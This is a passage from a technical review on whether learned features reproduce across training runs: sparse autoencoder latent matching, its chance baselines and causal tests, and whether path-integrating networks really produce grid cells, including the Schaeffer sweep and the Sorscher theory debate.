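An average cosine of 0.65 could mean that every latent has a mediocre match, or that about two-thirds have nearly perfect matches and the rest have poor ones. Paulo and Belrose plotted the individual cosines and found two clusters, one high and one low, so they reported the share of latents that matched. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same counterpart and both cosines were at least 0.7.

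The 0.7 threshold has become common, although it is fairly loose. It allows an angle of up to about 45° between the two directions, so one direction can account for only half (0.7² = 0.49) of the other's squared length. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a short explanation of each latent. In one pair with a cosine of 0.97, both explanations described adverbs of frequency such as "often", and in a pair at 0.75 both described percent signs. In a pair at 0.44, one described abbreviations in legal citations and the other punctuation marks. These examples were hand-picked, partly for how well the explanations scored, so they do not show how often the threshold misclassifies a pair.

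The threshold is needed even when the encoder and decoder matchings agree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that both matchings can choose the same partner even when the cosines are moderate. In the example, A2 is paired with B2 at a cosine of only 0.30 because B1 is taken. If the encoder vectors had similar cosines, the encoder matching would make the same choice.

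For a single latent, Gerasimov and colleagues estimate a reappearance probability. They choose one SAE as the anchor, train N others with different seeds, and count the SAEs in which some latent has a cosine of at least 0.7 with latent i of the anchor. If that happens in Xᵢ of them, the estimate is

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

A latent is stable if p̂ᵢ, the fraction of the N SAEs in which it reappears, is at least 0.95, and unstable if p̂ᵢ is at most 0.05. In the main experiment N was 95, so a stable latent had to reappear in at least 91 SAEs, and an unstable one could reappear in at most four.

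Few researchers can train 96 SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same threshold with only two comparison SAEs in its main experiments. It labels a latent stable if it has a match in both and unstable if it has a match in neither. A latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 would be labelled stable 49% of the time and unstable 9% of the time. Such labels are good enough for comparing large groups of latents, but not for deciding whether to trust a particular one.

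The shared fraction also depends on whether the denominator includes dead latents, which never activate and are found in many SAEs. If 400 of 1,000 latents have a match and 200 of the rest are dead, the matched latents make up 40% of all latents but 50% of the live ones.

### The match to expect by chance

Two dictionaries of random directions will contain some similar pairs, because each latent is matched to the most similar of many candidates. Their similarity can be estimated from the cosine between a fixed unit vector in d dimensions and a random one, which is the random vector's coordinate along the fixed one. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, and for large d it is close to normally distributed.

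The chance that a normal variable lies more than t standard deviations above its mean falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among F random directions, we expect about F × e^(−t²/2) above that level. This number drops to one when t = √(2 ln F), so the best cosine is near

√(2 ln F / d)

For F = 16,384 latents in d = 768 dimensions, the formula gives approximately 0.16, and a finer calculation gives about 0.14. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance for these values. A dictionary a thousand times larger would raise the formula's value only to 0.21.

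The number of dimensions has a much stronger effect. With 16,384 latents in 128 dimensions, the formula gives 0.39. The normal approximation fails in very few dimensions, but an exact calculation for eight dimensions gives a typical absolute cosine of nearly 0.7 between a given direction and the best match among 16 random ones. Song and colleagues ran one of their tests on artificial data with 16 known directions in eight dimensions, so a score of 0.7 there would mean much less than the same score in a language model.

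The baseline also depends on the matching method. One-to-one matching gives a lower chance score than maximum-cosine matching because it uses each feature only once, so some features can't be paired with their closest match. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, accounts for this by running the same Hungarian matching on two random dictionaries of the same size and reporting that score beside the real one.

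*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* makes this a general rule for SAE benchmarks, with a separate random-dictionary baseline for each metric. It also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. Five SAEs give ten pairs, but each SAE appears in four of them, so the pairs provide less information than ten independent measurements. In short training runs on a fixed store of activations, reconstruction error could appear to level off while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. A researcher who checked only reconstruction error would have thought these SAEs were fully trained.

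In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated the random baseline from the statistics of the largest of many random cosines, and it matched simulations to within 0.03% for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. In a small network trained on arithmetic with remainders (d = 128), the SAEs eventually reached a mean maximum cosine of 0.73, which was 2.44 times chance and implies a chance level of about 0.30. In the larger language model Pythia 410M, the scores were 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. These multiples are hard to compare because even identical dictionaries in the small network could score only 3.3 times chance (1 / 0.30). An alternative is to measure how far the SAEs get from chance to a perfect match, which for the small network is (0.73 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 61% of the distance.

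Two SAEs can match better than random directions without having found the same features. A layer's activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and two SAEs might agree because both follow the directions of greatest variation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore includes SAEs trained on random vectors with the same variances and correlations between units as the real activations. The training procedure can also create agreement. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, the similarity between seeds jumped to 0.888 at the tenth pass through the data and later fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts. Earlier researchers had matched features between layers using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose note that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, so some of the agreement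 may have come from shared initial weights.

### Matching by activations and by causal effect

Decoder cosine compares only what two latents add to the reconstruction when they are active. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that it does not test whether the latents are active on the same tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model processes). Researchers can test this by running both SAEs on the same text and correlating the latents' activations.

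Activations are also easier to compare than directions when the SAEs come from separately trained language models, because the units that make up a direction in one model have no fixed counterparts in the other. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that reconstruction failed badly when an SAE trained on one copy of Pythia 70M was applied directly to copies trained from other seeds. But researchers can run both models on the same text and compare when the SAEs' latents activate. However, the result depends on the text, and comparing latents that rarely activate requires a lot of it.

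Li also tested whether matched latents have similar causal effects, using SAEs trained on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution, recorded how the model's final output changed, and then did the same with the latent's match in an SAE trained from another seed. The match passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Li compared 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings, and 12% to 70% passed, depending on the setting. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents.

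Li also derived the size of the mismatch at the layer where the removal takes place, before the rest of the model processes it:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all tokens, and r is the overall size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. An identical pair has an error of 0, and removing nothing (r = 0) has an error of 1. Suppose c is 0.95 and r is 1. If ρ is also 0.95, the error is about 0.20 and the pair passes the same limit of 0.25. If ρ is only 0.6, the error is 0.86, only slightly better than removing nothing, even though the decoder directions are almost the same.

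The formula can also be used to check the usual threshold, a decoder cosine of 0.7. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)², reached when r = cρ. Keeping this below 0.25 requires cρ to be at least 0.87, so a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fails even if both latents are active on exactly the same tokens. When Li fitted thresholds to predict the result of the causal test from directions alone, the best were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. This rule was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in any setting, and the rule based on the layer error for at most 1.3%. A threshold of 0.7 may therefore be adequate for finding a related latent, but it is too low for finding one that can replace the original in an experiment.

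In an extreme case, Li moved an SAE's encoder weights among its latents and left the decoder directions in place. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but the latents responded to different inputs, and none passed the causal test. Such failures also arise in ordinary training. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), where the true features were known, removing the matched latent from a good SAE had no effect for two of 22 features, even though both had cosines above 0.9999. In a deliberately degraded SAE, removal had no effect for 17 of 22, and one latent had a cosine of 0.92 with a true feature but never activated for it. Across the two SAEs, the cosine had a correlation of 0.657 with a logarithmic measure of causal effect, so better geometric matches usually scored better on the causal measure, with serious exceptions.

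One-to-one matching can also miss a feature that one SAE represents with a single latent and another splits across several. If one SAE has a latent for legal text and another has separate latents for contracts and court rulings, neither of those two will have a high cosine with the legal-text latent or the same effect, but the two together might. Li therefore also tests replacements built from up to eight latents of the second SAE.

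### Untrained networks as a control

A latent can recur in every SAE and have a clear explanation without depending on anything the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how far explanations depend on training. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In some versions, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In others, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, and randomised the other weights. They also used versions with the model's weights from before training.

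Another language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, based on text that activated the latent. To score the explanation, the model read passages with some tokens marked and judged from the explanation alone whether the marks showed where the latent was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. The scores fell close to chance only in a further control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

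That control suggests that random models do so well because, with fixed random weights, a token still has the same embedding each time it appears, and later layers preserve much of this regularity. An SAE can therefore find a latent for a particular word, which is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activations spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if latents there represented more abstract ideas. In random models it stayed low, with latents tied to one or a few tokens. A good explanation score is therefore weak evidence of learning when the latent responds to a single word, and stronger evidence when it responds to many different wordings of the same idea.

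The scores do separate trained from random models in some cases. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues found that random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively poorly. They also cite work on models trained on chess games, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that scores vary greatly with the details of the scoring procedure, so the comparison is fair only if both sets of latents are scored in the same way.

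*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learns. These SAEs remained competitive with fully trained ones on four common measures of quality. Frozen decoders from two seeds would match only at chance level, so good scores on those measures cannot substitute for checking whether latents match across seeds.

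## Grid cells: a sweep of more than 11,000 networks

### The claim that navigation produces grid cells

Two papers from 2018 started this line of work. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. A recurrent network's activations at one moment feed into its activations at the next, so it can keep a running estimate of position. After training, some units fired at several spots on a regular lattice. Others fired along one wall or in parallel bands, and neuroscientists have found cells of both of these kinds in the entorhinal cortex. Cueva and Wei concluded that these cells may be a natural way to represent space efficiently.

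However, their networks formed rectangular lattices in a square arena, whereas rats' grid cells often form triangular lattices even in a square room. The lattices also lacked the variety of spacings that real grid cells have. They appeared only when training added random noise to the units and penalised high activity, as a stand-in for the energy a neuron uses to fire.

In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal maps in a larger network. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, describe its units as only "somewhat griddy". The units were in a layer trained with heavy dropout, which randomly silences units during training.

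In 2019, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues rebuilt both models, along with a simpler one-layer network, for *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. They used a population of simulated place cells as the readout target and tried different shapes for the cells' firing fields. With a broad, simple bump, all three networks developed square lattices. With a bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition, they developed irregular patterns, which became hexagonal once the researchers ruled out negative activations. The researchers acknowledged that the patterns depend "sensitively" on the shape of the fields, but also wrote that diverse architectures "all converge to a grid-like solution". Their later paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, lists as its first result that networks trained to path-integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid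 cells.

Two years after the first of these theory papers, Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues, in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, compared such networks with recordings from mice. They took the earlier results to suggest that grid cells arise naturally as a solution to path integration. If so, most networks that learn path integration should have grid-like units, regardless of the experimenter's other choices.

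### What the sweep varied

Schaeffer and colleagues used code from the earlier papers and varied the following choices:

| Choice | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | simple recurrent network, LSTM, GRU, UGRNN |
| Activation function | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, linear |
| Optimiser | SGD, Adam, RMSProp |
| Readout target | Cartesian, polar, Gaussian, difference of Gaussians, difference of softmaxes |
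| Loss | squared error for Cartesian targets, distance along the shortest path for polar ones, cross-entropy for the other three |
| Other | dropout, method of drawing the initial weights, penalty on large weights, seed |

The LSTM, GRU and UGRNN are gated networks, which learn when to keep stored information and when to overwrite it. The ReLU activation function enforces the rule against negative activations by setting negative sums to zero.

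A Cartesian target is a pair of coordinates, and a polar target is a distance and an angle. The other three targets are populations of output cells, each with a preferred spot in the arena. For a Gaussian target, a cell whose preferred spot is at distance d from the animal should have the activity

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

which is 1 at the spot itself and falls off smoothly over a distance set by the width σ. The two "difference" targets subtract a wider bump from a narrow one, which can give each cell a ring of inhibition around its preferred spot. For these targets, Schaeffer and colleagues also varied the width of the narrow bump, the ratio of the two widths, and the relative heights of the two bumps. In some runs they gave output cells different widths or several preferred spots.

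Cartesian and difference-of-softmaxes networks were trained with different losses as well as different targets, so a difference in their results could come from either or both. The three bump-shaped targets all used cross-entropy, so comparisons among them avoid this problem.

A network must track its position to keep its error within the 10 cm limit, since always guessing the centre of the arena would give an average error of about 84 cm. The test for grid cells is lenient because one unit is enough to pass, but its threshold of 0.8 is higher than the 0.3 that Nayebi and colleagues used. Schaeffer and colleagues raised it because artificial units with scores above 0.4 often looked nothing like grid cells.

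The focus on settings close to earlier successes left some others out, including two that matter for interpreting the results.

### Which targets produced grids

Nearly 90% of the more than 11,000 networks learned the task, and about 10% of those had grid-like activity, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). Schaeffer and colleagues put the second figure below 10%. At most about a thousand networks therefore had even one unit that qualified as grid-like.

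Cartesian, polar and Gaussian targets never produced grid cells, while the difference of softmaxes did. The overall rate of 10% therefore depends heavily on the mix of targets in the sweep, and the differences between targets are better evidence. Networks could learn accurate path integration with any of these targets, so it doesn't require grid-like units and doesn't usually produce them.

The result for Cartesian targets is partly consistent with what Cueva and Wei found. The sweep included dropout and a penalty on large weights, but not the noise or the penalty on activity, without which Cueva and Wei also saw no lattices. Together, the results indicate that networks trained on Cartesian targets can form lattices when such conditions are added, but that training on path integration alone isn't enough.

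Results for Gaussian targets conflict more directly. Sorscher and colleagues reported square lattices in recurrent networks trained with broad Gaussian bumps. Schaeffer and colleagues found neither square nor hexagonal lattices beyond what filtered noise would produce. They also tried the Gaussian target of Banino and colleagues with that group's architecture and saw no lattices once they removed the 50% dropout, so here, too, the lattices depended on something other than the navigation task. They did not publish the data for this test.

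### The target in the papers and the target in the code

Three of the earlier papers, including the one by Nayebi and colleagues, describe the target as a difference of Gaussians with equal heights:

exp(−d² / 2σ_E²) − exp(−d² / 2σ_I²)

Here σ_E is the width of the narrow, excitatory bump and σ_I is the width of the broad, inhibitory one. When Schaeffer and colleagues read the code, they found a difference of softmaxes instead. A softmax divides each cell's value by the sum over all the cells, so the values add up to 1. The code applied a softmax to the narrow bumps and the broad bumps separately, then subtracted one result from the other.

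This change gives the target a different shape. With equal heights, the two bumps cancel at the cell's preferred spot, and their difference is negative everywhere else because the broad bump is higher there. The softmax changes the heights by dividing each bump by the sum of all the cells' bumps of the same width. If the cells cover the arena evenly, this sum is (σ_I/σ_E)² times as large for the broad bumps as for the narrow ones, away from the walls. The division therefore makes the narrow bump taller than the broad one by the same factor. When the broad bump is twice as wide, the narrow one becomes four times as tall as the broad one.

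The table shows the resulting activity for σ_E = 12 cm and σ_I = 24 cm, with the height of the broad bump set to 1 in both cases:

| Distance from preferred spot | Equal heights | Difference of softmaxes (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 12 cm | −0.28 | 1.54 |
| 24 cm | −0.47 | −0.07 |
| 36 cm | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| 48 cm | −0.14 | −0.13 |

The right-hand column has a strong peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition, while the middle column has only the ring. Schaeffer and colleagues got no grids when they trained networks on the equal-height version, even though they tried various widths and the other settings were ideal. Someone who rebuilt the model from the published description would therefore probably have failed to reproduce its main result.

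The researchers then let the two heights vary freely. The theory of Sorscher and colleagues, which uses Fourier analysis to predict when periodic patterns form, says that most networks within a certain range of height ratios should develop lattices. No networks outside that range developed lattices, but most networks inside it didn't either. The 1,086 runs discussed earlier searched this range densely. The run that beat the difference of softmaxes had a height ratio of about 3.57, close to the 4 in the example above, but its two sibling runs failed.

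Surprisingly, a difference-of-Gaussians target often failed to produce grids, even though it was very close to the difference-of-softmaxes target that worked. Each softmax adds up to 1, so the outputs of a difference-of-softmaxes population add up to exactly zero wherever the animal is, even beside a wall. Gaussians with fixed heights do not guarantee this balance. Whether or not this explains the gap, a small change to the target was often enough to make the grids disappear.

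### Grid spacing and modules

Schaeffer and colleagues next kept the difference of softmaxes and varied the width of its narrow bump, training three networks at each width. The lattice spacing grew steadily with the width. Since the programmer chooses the width, the spacing in these networks is not a prediction about the spacing in the brain.

Width also affects whether lattices appear. Grid-like units were common at 12 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues report in their summary of the paper that such units were much rarer at 11 cm or 13 cm. A researcher who started with either of those widths might have concluded that this target doesn't produce grids.

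Almost every network had just one cluster of spacings, meaning a single module. Animals have several modules. Each module's lattice repeats, so it gives the same signal at many places, and only the combination of several spacings identifies a position over a large area. Another research group independently reported the same failure to produce several modules while the paper was under review.

The researchers also pooled the spacings from networks trained at different widths, as if each network were one module of a larger system. The ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the roughly 1.4 found in animals. This comparison adds little, because similar widths tend to produce similar spacings. The more serious problem is that individual networks had no second module.

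### More realistic place cells

In all the successful networks, each output cell had one preferred spot, and all the firing fields had the same width. A real place cell can respond to as many as 20 locations, according to the McGovern Institute, and firing fields differ in width both within and between cells. Real firing fields also cluster around walls, landmarks and rewards, and they have no inhibitory ring.

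To test whether this matters, Schaeffer and colleagues took the settings that had produced the best grids and made the target more varied. The output cells now had an average of four preferred spots each, and widths ranged from 6 cm to 1 metre. The networks learned to track position as accurately as before, but none developed grid cells.

The researchers' summary calls this a small amount of variation, but a nearly seventeenfold range of widths isn't small. A change of 1 cm in a uniform population can be enough to make grids rare, so it would have been surprising if grids had survived here. The test is still fair for the claim about the brain, because the varied target is the realistic one and a network can learn it without grid-like units.

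Dorrell and Whittington consider the narrow range of working settings interesting but "clearly not fatal", because the brain could use those settings. They see the shape of the target as a bigger problem, because the model produces hexagons only with differences of Gaussians, which fit real place cells less well than Gaussian bumps do. They add that a special relationship of this kind between place cells and grid cells could be a prediction worth testing, but that there is currently no evidence for it.

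The sweep also affects how much credit the models should get for matching the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues think it very unlikely that anyone training networks to path-integrate would have predicted grid cells if neuroscientists had not already discovered them. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who was not involved in the work, told the McGovern Institute something similar. He said that training a network and then testing its prediction in the brain is informative whatever the outcome, but that reproducing a known result is less impressive because the researcher can adjust the network's many parameters until the result appears.

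### Why high scores against mouse recordings did not settle the matter

Before the sweep, Nayebi and colleagues had found apparently strong support for these networks. They used recordings of 620 entorhinal cells from 12 mice and treated each network as though it were another animal. For each mouse cell, they fitted a weighted sum of the network units' firing maps to the cell's own map, using a random 20% of the squares in the arena, and tested it on the remaining 80%. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual maps. They also predicted each mouse's cells from those of other mice to estimate the best score a model could achieve.

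By this standard, their best network, a UGRNN with ReLU units and a place-cell target, explained nearly 100% of the explainable variance. It still explained about 90% when the researchers trained it in a larger arena than the mice had used. In the sweep, however, this type of network developed only one module and depended on an unrealistic target.

Part of the answer is that the score uses weighted sums of units instead of matching individual units. Nayebi and colleagues first paired each mouse cell with the single most similar cell in another mouse, and this captured only about half of the variability in the cells' responses. Weighted sums did much better, which was a good reason to use them. But a weighted sum can reproduce a hexagonal map from units whose own maps aren't hexagonal. The reported score is also the median over all the cells, and most cells in the entorhinal cortex aren't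 grid cells, so a network could get grid cells wrong and still have an excellent median.

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a further explanation, that networks score higher when their activity has more dimensions. A standard measure of this is the participation ratio. To calculate it, a researcher finds the perpendicular directions along which a network's activity varies independently, starting with the direction of greatest variance. If the variances along these directions are λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, then

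participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If one of the ten has variance 91 and the other nine each have variance 1, the ratio is 100² / (91² + 9) ≈ 1.2, because nearly all the variance lies along one direction. The participation ratio is therefore roughly an effective number of dimensions, and it can be far below the number of units.

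A weighted sum can only combine patterns that the units' maps already contain. If almost all the maps are versions of one pattern, the regression has little else to combine. In principle it could amplify the weak patterns with very large weights, but Nayebi and colleagues' method penalises large weights. A network with many different maps gives the regression more patterns to combine, whether or not any of the maps resembles a real cell's. Testing on held-out squares doesn't remove this advantage, because firing maps are smooth, so a regression that fits some squares well usually fits their neighbours well too.

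To check the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks with the five architectures Nayebi and colleagues had used, five seeds for each, and compared their average participation ratios with the published scores. Architectures with higher ratios had higher scores. The researchers warned that this is not yet strong evidence, and the comparison rests on only five averages. They did not have the original data or analysis code, so they could not test directly whether dimensionality was responsible. But they had predicted the same relationship in other species and senses, and two independent groups then found it in models of macaque vision and human hearing.

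One of Nayebi and colleagues' controls suggests that dimensionality is not the whole explanation. They predicted the mouse cells directly from the simulated place cells, without a network in between, and captured only about half of the explainable variance, even though each simulated cell had a different map. This doesn't refute the dimensionality explanation, because a population with many different maps can still have a low participation ratio. But it does suggest that the trained networks contain some useful structure beyond the target itself.

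A high score is weak evidence about grid cells because it has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve them. If a network with the brain's own features and a network with merely varied features would both score well, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

In another comparison, which seems more relevant, Nayebi and colleagues found that the distribution of grid scores in their best network was statistically indistinguishable from the distribution in mice. But for most architectures, untrained networks matched the mouse distribution better than trained ones did, so a good match is weak evidence that learning to navigate produced it.

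They also tested whether the networks relied on their grid-like units. In the two best networks, 21–24% of the units in the layer had a grid score above 0.3. Silencing such units worsened navigation by at most a few per cent, and silencing the same number of other units had a similar effect. Grid-like units therefore don't seem especially important for path integration, even in networks that have them.

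### An earlier study of learning rate and gradient clipping

Two years before the large sweep, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) found in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* that the shape of the lattice depends on details of training. They started from the code of Banino and colleagues and varied the learning rate (0.001 or 0.00001) and the gradient clipping. Gradient clipping caps the error signal that changes the weights, so that no single batch of data can change them too much. They set the cap to 1, which is loose, or 0.00001, which is very strict.

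Of the four combinations, only the low learning rate with strict clipping gave hexagonal lattices. At the high learning rate, the units began to form square lattices, which became widespread when clipping was also loose. Learning rate and clipping therefore interact, as loss and architecture do in the hypothetical table above. Li and colleagues noticed that hexagons appeared when the loss fell smoothly during training and squares when it fell more abruptly.

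Li and colleagues gave no seed counts, so it is unclear how reliably each combination leads to its pattern. They also did not compare the maps with filtered noise, a comparison that later raised a serious problem for the hexagonal units in the original network. But their study tests training settings that the 2022 sweep by Schaeffer and colleagues missed. That sweep used learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.005, all well above the one that gave Li and colleagues hexagons, and did not vary gradient clipping. Its failure to get grids from Gaussian targets therefore doesn't show what would happen under slow, tightly clipped training. The optimisers and architectures also differ between the two studies, so the learning rates are not directly comparable.

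The target also mattered in the smaller study. When Li and colleagues confined the simulated place cells to half of the arena or less, they saw no clear lattices, even though the loss fell very low.

Li and colleagues drew almost the opposite conclusion from Schaeffer and colleagues' later one. They trained a network without any memory to work out its position from a single image of the room, and it also developed grid-like maps. They took this as a sign that grid cells are a general way of representing space. But a network that sees one image at a time, in shuffled order, cannot be adding up movements. If its maps are real lattices, grid-like units can form without path integration, and the 2022 sweep shows that path integration is not enough to produce them. Li and colleagues could not explain why the learning rate and clipping had such a strong effect, and wrote that getting a hexagonal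 grid still required tuning the network by hand.

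## Grid cells: can a theory predict where the feature appears?

A sweep can find the settings that produce a feature without explaining why they work. For grid cells, Sorscher and colleagues published a theory three years before the large sweep. It uses the readout target and the activation function to predict whether a lattice should form, so the sweep's results can test it.

### From the target to a lattice

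Sorscher and colleagues focused on the last step of the navigation problem, where one layer of weights turns the activations of the network's units into the activity of the output cells. The network needs this step however it processes velocities. They worked out which firing maps make the step most accurate.

Take a single unit. Let g be its firing map, written as a list with one number per patch of floor, and let P contain the target activity of every output cell at every patch. If the readout weights are the best possible and the overall size of g is fixed, the error is smallest when gᵀΣg is largest, where Σ = PPᵀ. This Σ is the target's correlation matrix. Its entry for two patches is large and positive if the output cells should respond similarly at both. Training that follows the slope of gᵀΣg changes the map according to

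dg/dt = Σg − cg

where the constant c limits the map's size. Activation at one place therefore strengthens activation wherever the target is similar, and weakens it wherever the target is opposite.

If the output cells cover the floor evenly and their firing fields have the same round shape, the similarity of two patches depends only on the distance between them. The equation then acts separately on plane waves, which are parallel stripes of high and low activation with a certain wavelength and direction. Sorscher and colleagues show that each wave's growth rate is the target's power at that frequency:

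growth rate(k) = |p̃(k)|²

Here k is 2π divided by the wavelength, and p̃ is the Fourier transform of one output cell's firing field, which measures how much of each wave the field contains. The fastest-growing wavelength comes to dominate the map. If the field is round, growth doesn't depend on direction, so waves of this wavelength grow equally fast in every direction and form a ring when plotted by frequency and direction.

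A ring alone does not give a regular lattice, because a unit can mix waves from any directions on it. The rule against negative activations favors a hexagonal lattice, which forms when three waves run at 120° to one another and their peaks coincide. Their sum rises to 3 times the height of one wave but falls only to −1.5 times. Scaled to the same variance, this pattern's deepest trough is 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.4 for stripes and 2 for a square lattice, so a network that cannot use negative activations loses least with the hexagonal pattern. In the formal proof, the penalty on negative activations contains a term that favors triples of waves whose frequency vectors add up to zero. Three vectors of equal length can do this only if they form an equilateral triangle. Many activation functions that treat positive and negative inputs differently should have the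 same effect.

### The ring for widths of 12 and 24 cm

In two dimensions, a Gaussian bump of height α and width σ has the Fourier transform 2πασ² exp(−σ²k²/2). For a narrow bump minus a broad one, this gives

p̃(k) = 2π [α_E σ_E² exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I² exp(−σ_I²k²/2)]

At k = 0 the wave is constant, and p̃ is the total of the firing field over the whole floor. Suppose the widths are 12 and 24 cm, the best settings in the sweep, and both heights are 1. Without the factor 2π, the total is 144 − 576 = −432. Its square exceeds the power at every other frequency, so the theory predicts a unit with nearly constant activation instead of a lattice. The two bumps cancel only if the narrow one is 576/144 = 4 times as tall as the broad one.

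Setting the slope of p̃ to zero gives the position of the ring:

k*² = [2 / (σ_I² − σ_E²)] × ln(α_I σ_I⁴ / α_E σ_E⁴)

With a height ratio of 4, the logarithm is ln 4 and k* is 0.080 per centimetre, which corresponds to a wavelength of 0.78 m. In a hexagonal lattice made of such waves, neighbouring peaks are 2/√3 wavelengths apart, or about 0.91 m. The table shows the power at several wavelengths as a percentage of the highest power for the same target:

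| Wavelength | Equal heights | Height ratio 3.57 | Height ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant (k = 0) | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| 2.20 m | 55% | 2% | 10% |
| 1.10 m | 7% | 60% | 72% |
| 0.78 m | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.55 m | 1% | 66% | 62% |

The equal-height target has only a faint ring at 0.55 m, with 1% of the power of the constant. It has no power at 0.78 m, where the balanced target peaks.

A difference of softmaxes has this balance at any pair of widths, because its two parts have equal totals. If the broad bump is twice as wide as the narrow one, the wavelength is about 6.5 times the narrow width, which explains why the lattice spacing in the sweep grew with the width. Sorscher and colleagues (2023) give the softmax formula and say it has "a slightly different normalization" from a difference of Gaussians. Under their theory, this difference can determine whether a lattice forms.

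Schaeffer and colleagues' peak formula has σ³ where the one above has σ⁴, because theirs is for one dimension. In one dimension, the bumps cancel at a height ratio of 2, and a ratio of 4 would put the peak at 1.11 m. The arena is two-dimensional, so the σ⁴ version applies. Under that version, the ring is stronger than the constant and its wavelength fits into a 2.2-metre arena for height ratios between about 2.8 and 13. This agrees with what Schaeffer and colleagues say, that the workable range covers less than a factor of ten.

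The one successful run in the dense search had a height ratio of 3.57. The theory puts its ring at 0.75 m and gives the constant 7% of the ring's power, so the run succeeded as expected. It is surprising that its two sibling runs failed, because they had the same target and the same ring.

### The case that the sweep confirmed the theory

Three months after the sweep appeared, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), whose work it had criticized, responded in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that the sweep's results were "entirely consistent" with the theory, because hexagonal grid cells emerge robustly where the theory predicts them and not elsewhere. On this view, the theory correctly predicts the absence of grids in many of the networks.

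Many of the sweep's results fit this reading. The theory rules out lattices for equal-height targets and for height ratios outside the workable range, and Schaeffer and colleagues found none in either case. Cartesian targets don't meet the theory's conditions, because they make the similarity of two positions depend on where they are in the room as well as on the distance between them.

The formula also roughly accounts for the loss of grids when the place cells are more realistic. If a softmax cell's broad bump is twice as wide as its narrow one, the cell favours waves longer than the arena once the narrow bump is wider than about 34 cm. Most of the cells in that test were above this width, and the rest favoured many different wavelengths, so there was no longer a single strong ring.

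These failures are strong evidence against the idea that learning to navigate is enough to produce grid cells, since that idea predicts grids in all these cases. They also support the theory, which predicted before the sweep that these networks would not develop grids. But most networks of this kind don't develop grids, so a much vaguer theory could also have predicted most of the failures. Predicting where grids do appear is a harder test, and the theory does worse on it because most of the difference-of-Gaussians networks inside the workable range did not develop the predicted lattices.

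### The rejoinder

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that the reply had confirmed their main point. The theory describes the frequencies in the target and includes neither velocities nor the process of adding them up. Networks without velocity input develop the same patterns when trained on the same targets. If a researcher chooses a target with a strong ring, the lattice comes from that choice, whether or not the network navigates.

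They also disputed that the theory predicts the outcome of training. A ring in the target seems to be necessary for hexagonal grids in these models, but the two failed sibling runs show that it isn't sufficient. The derivation assumes that every unit's activation is already a fixed function of position, which a recurrent network has to learn. It also assumes that the readout weights adjust much faster than the firing maps, that the arena has no edges, and that the units' maps are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two maps sums to zero over the floor. Many cells in a real grid module violate the last assumption because their maps overlap heavily. Any of these simplifications could explain why trained networks depart from the theory, and the sweep does not show which one matters.

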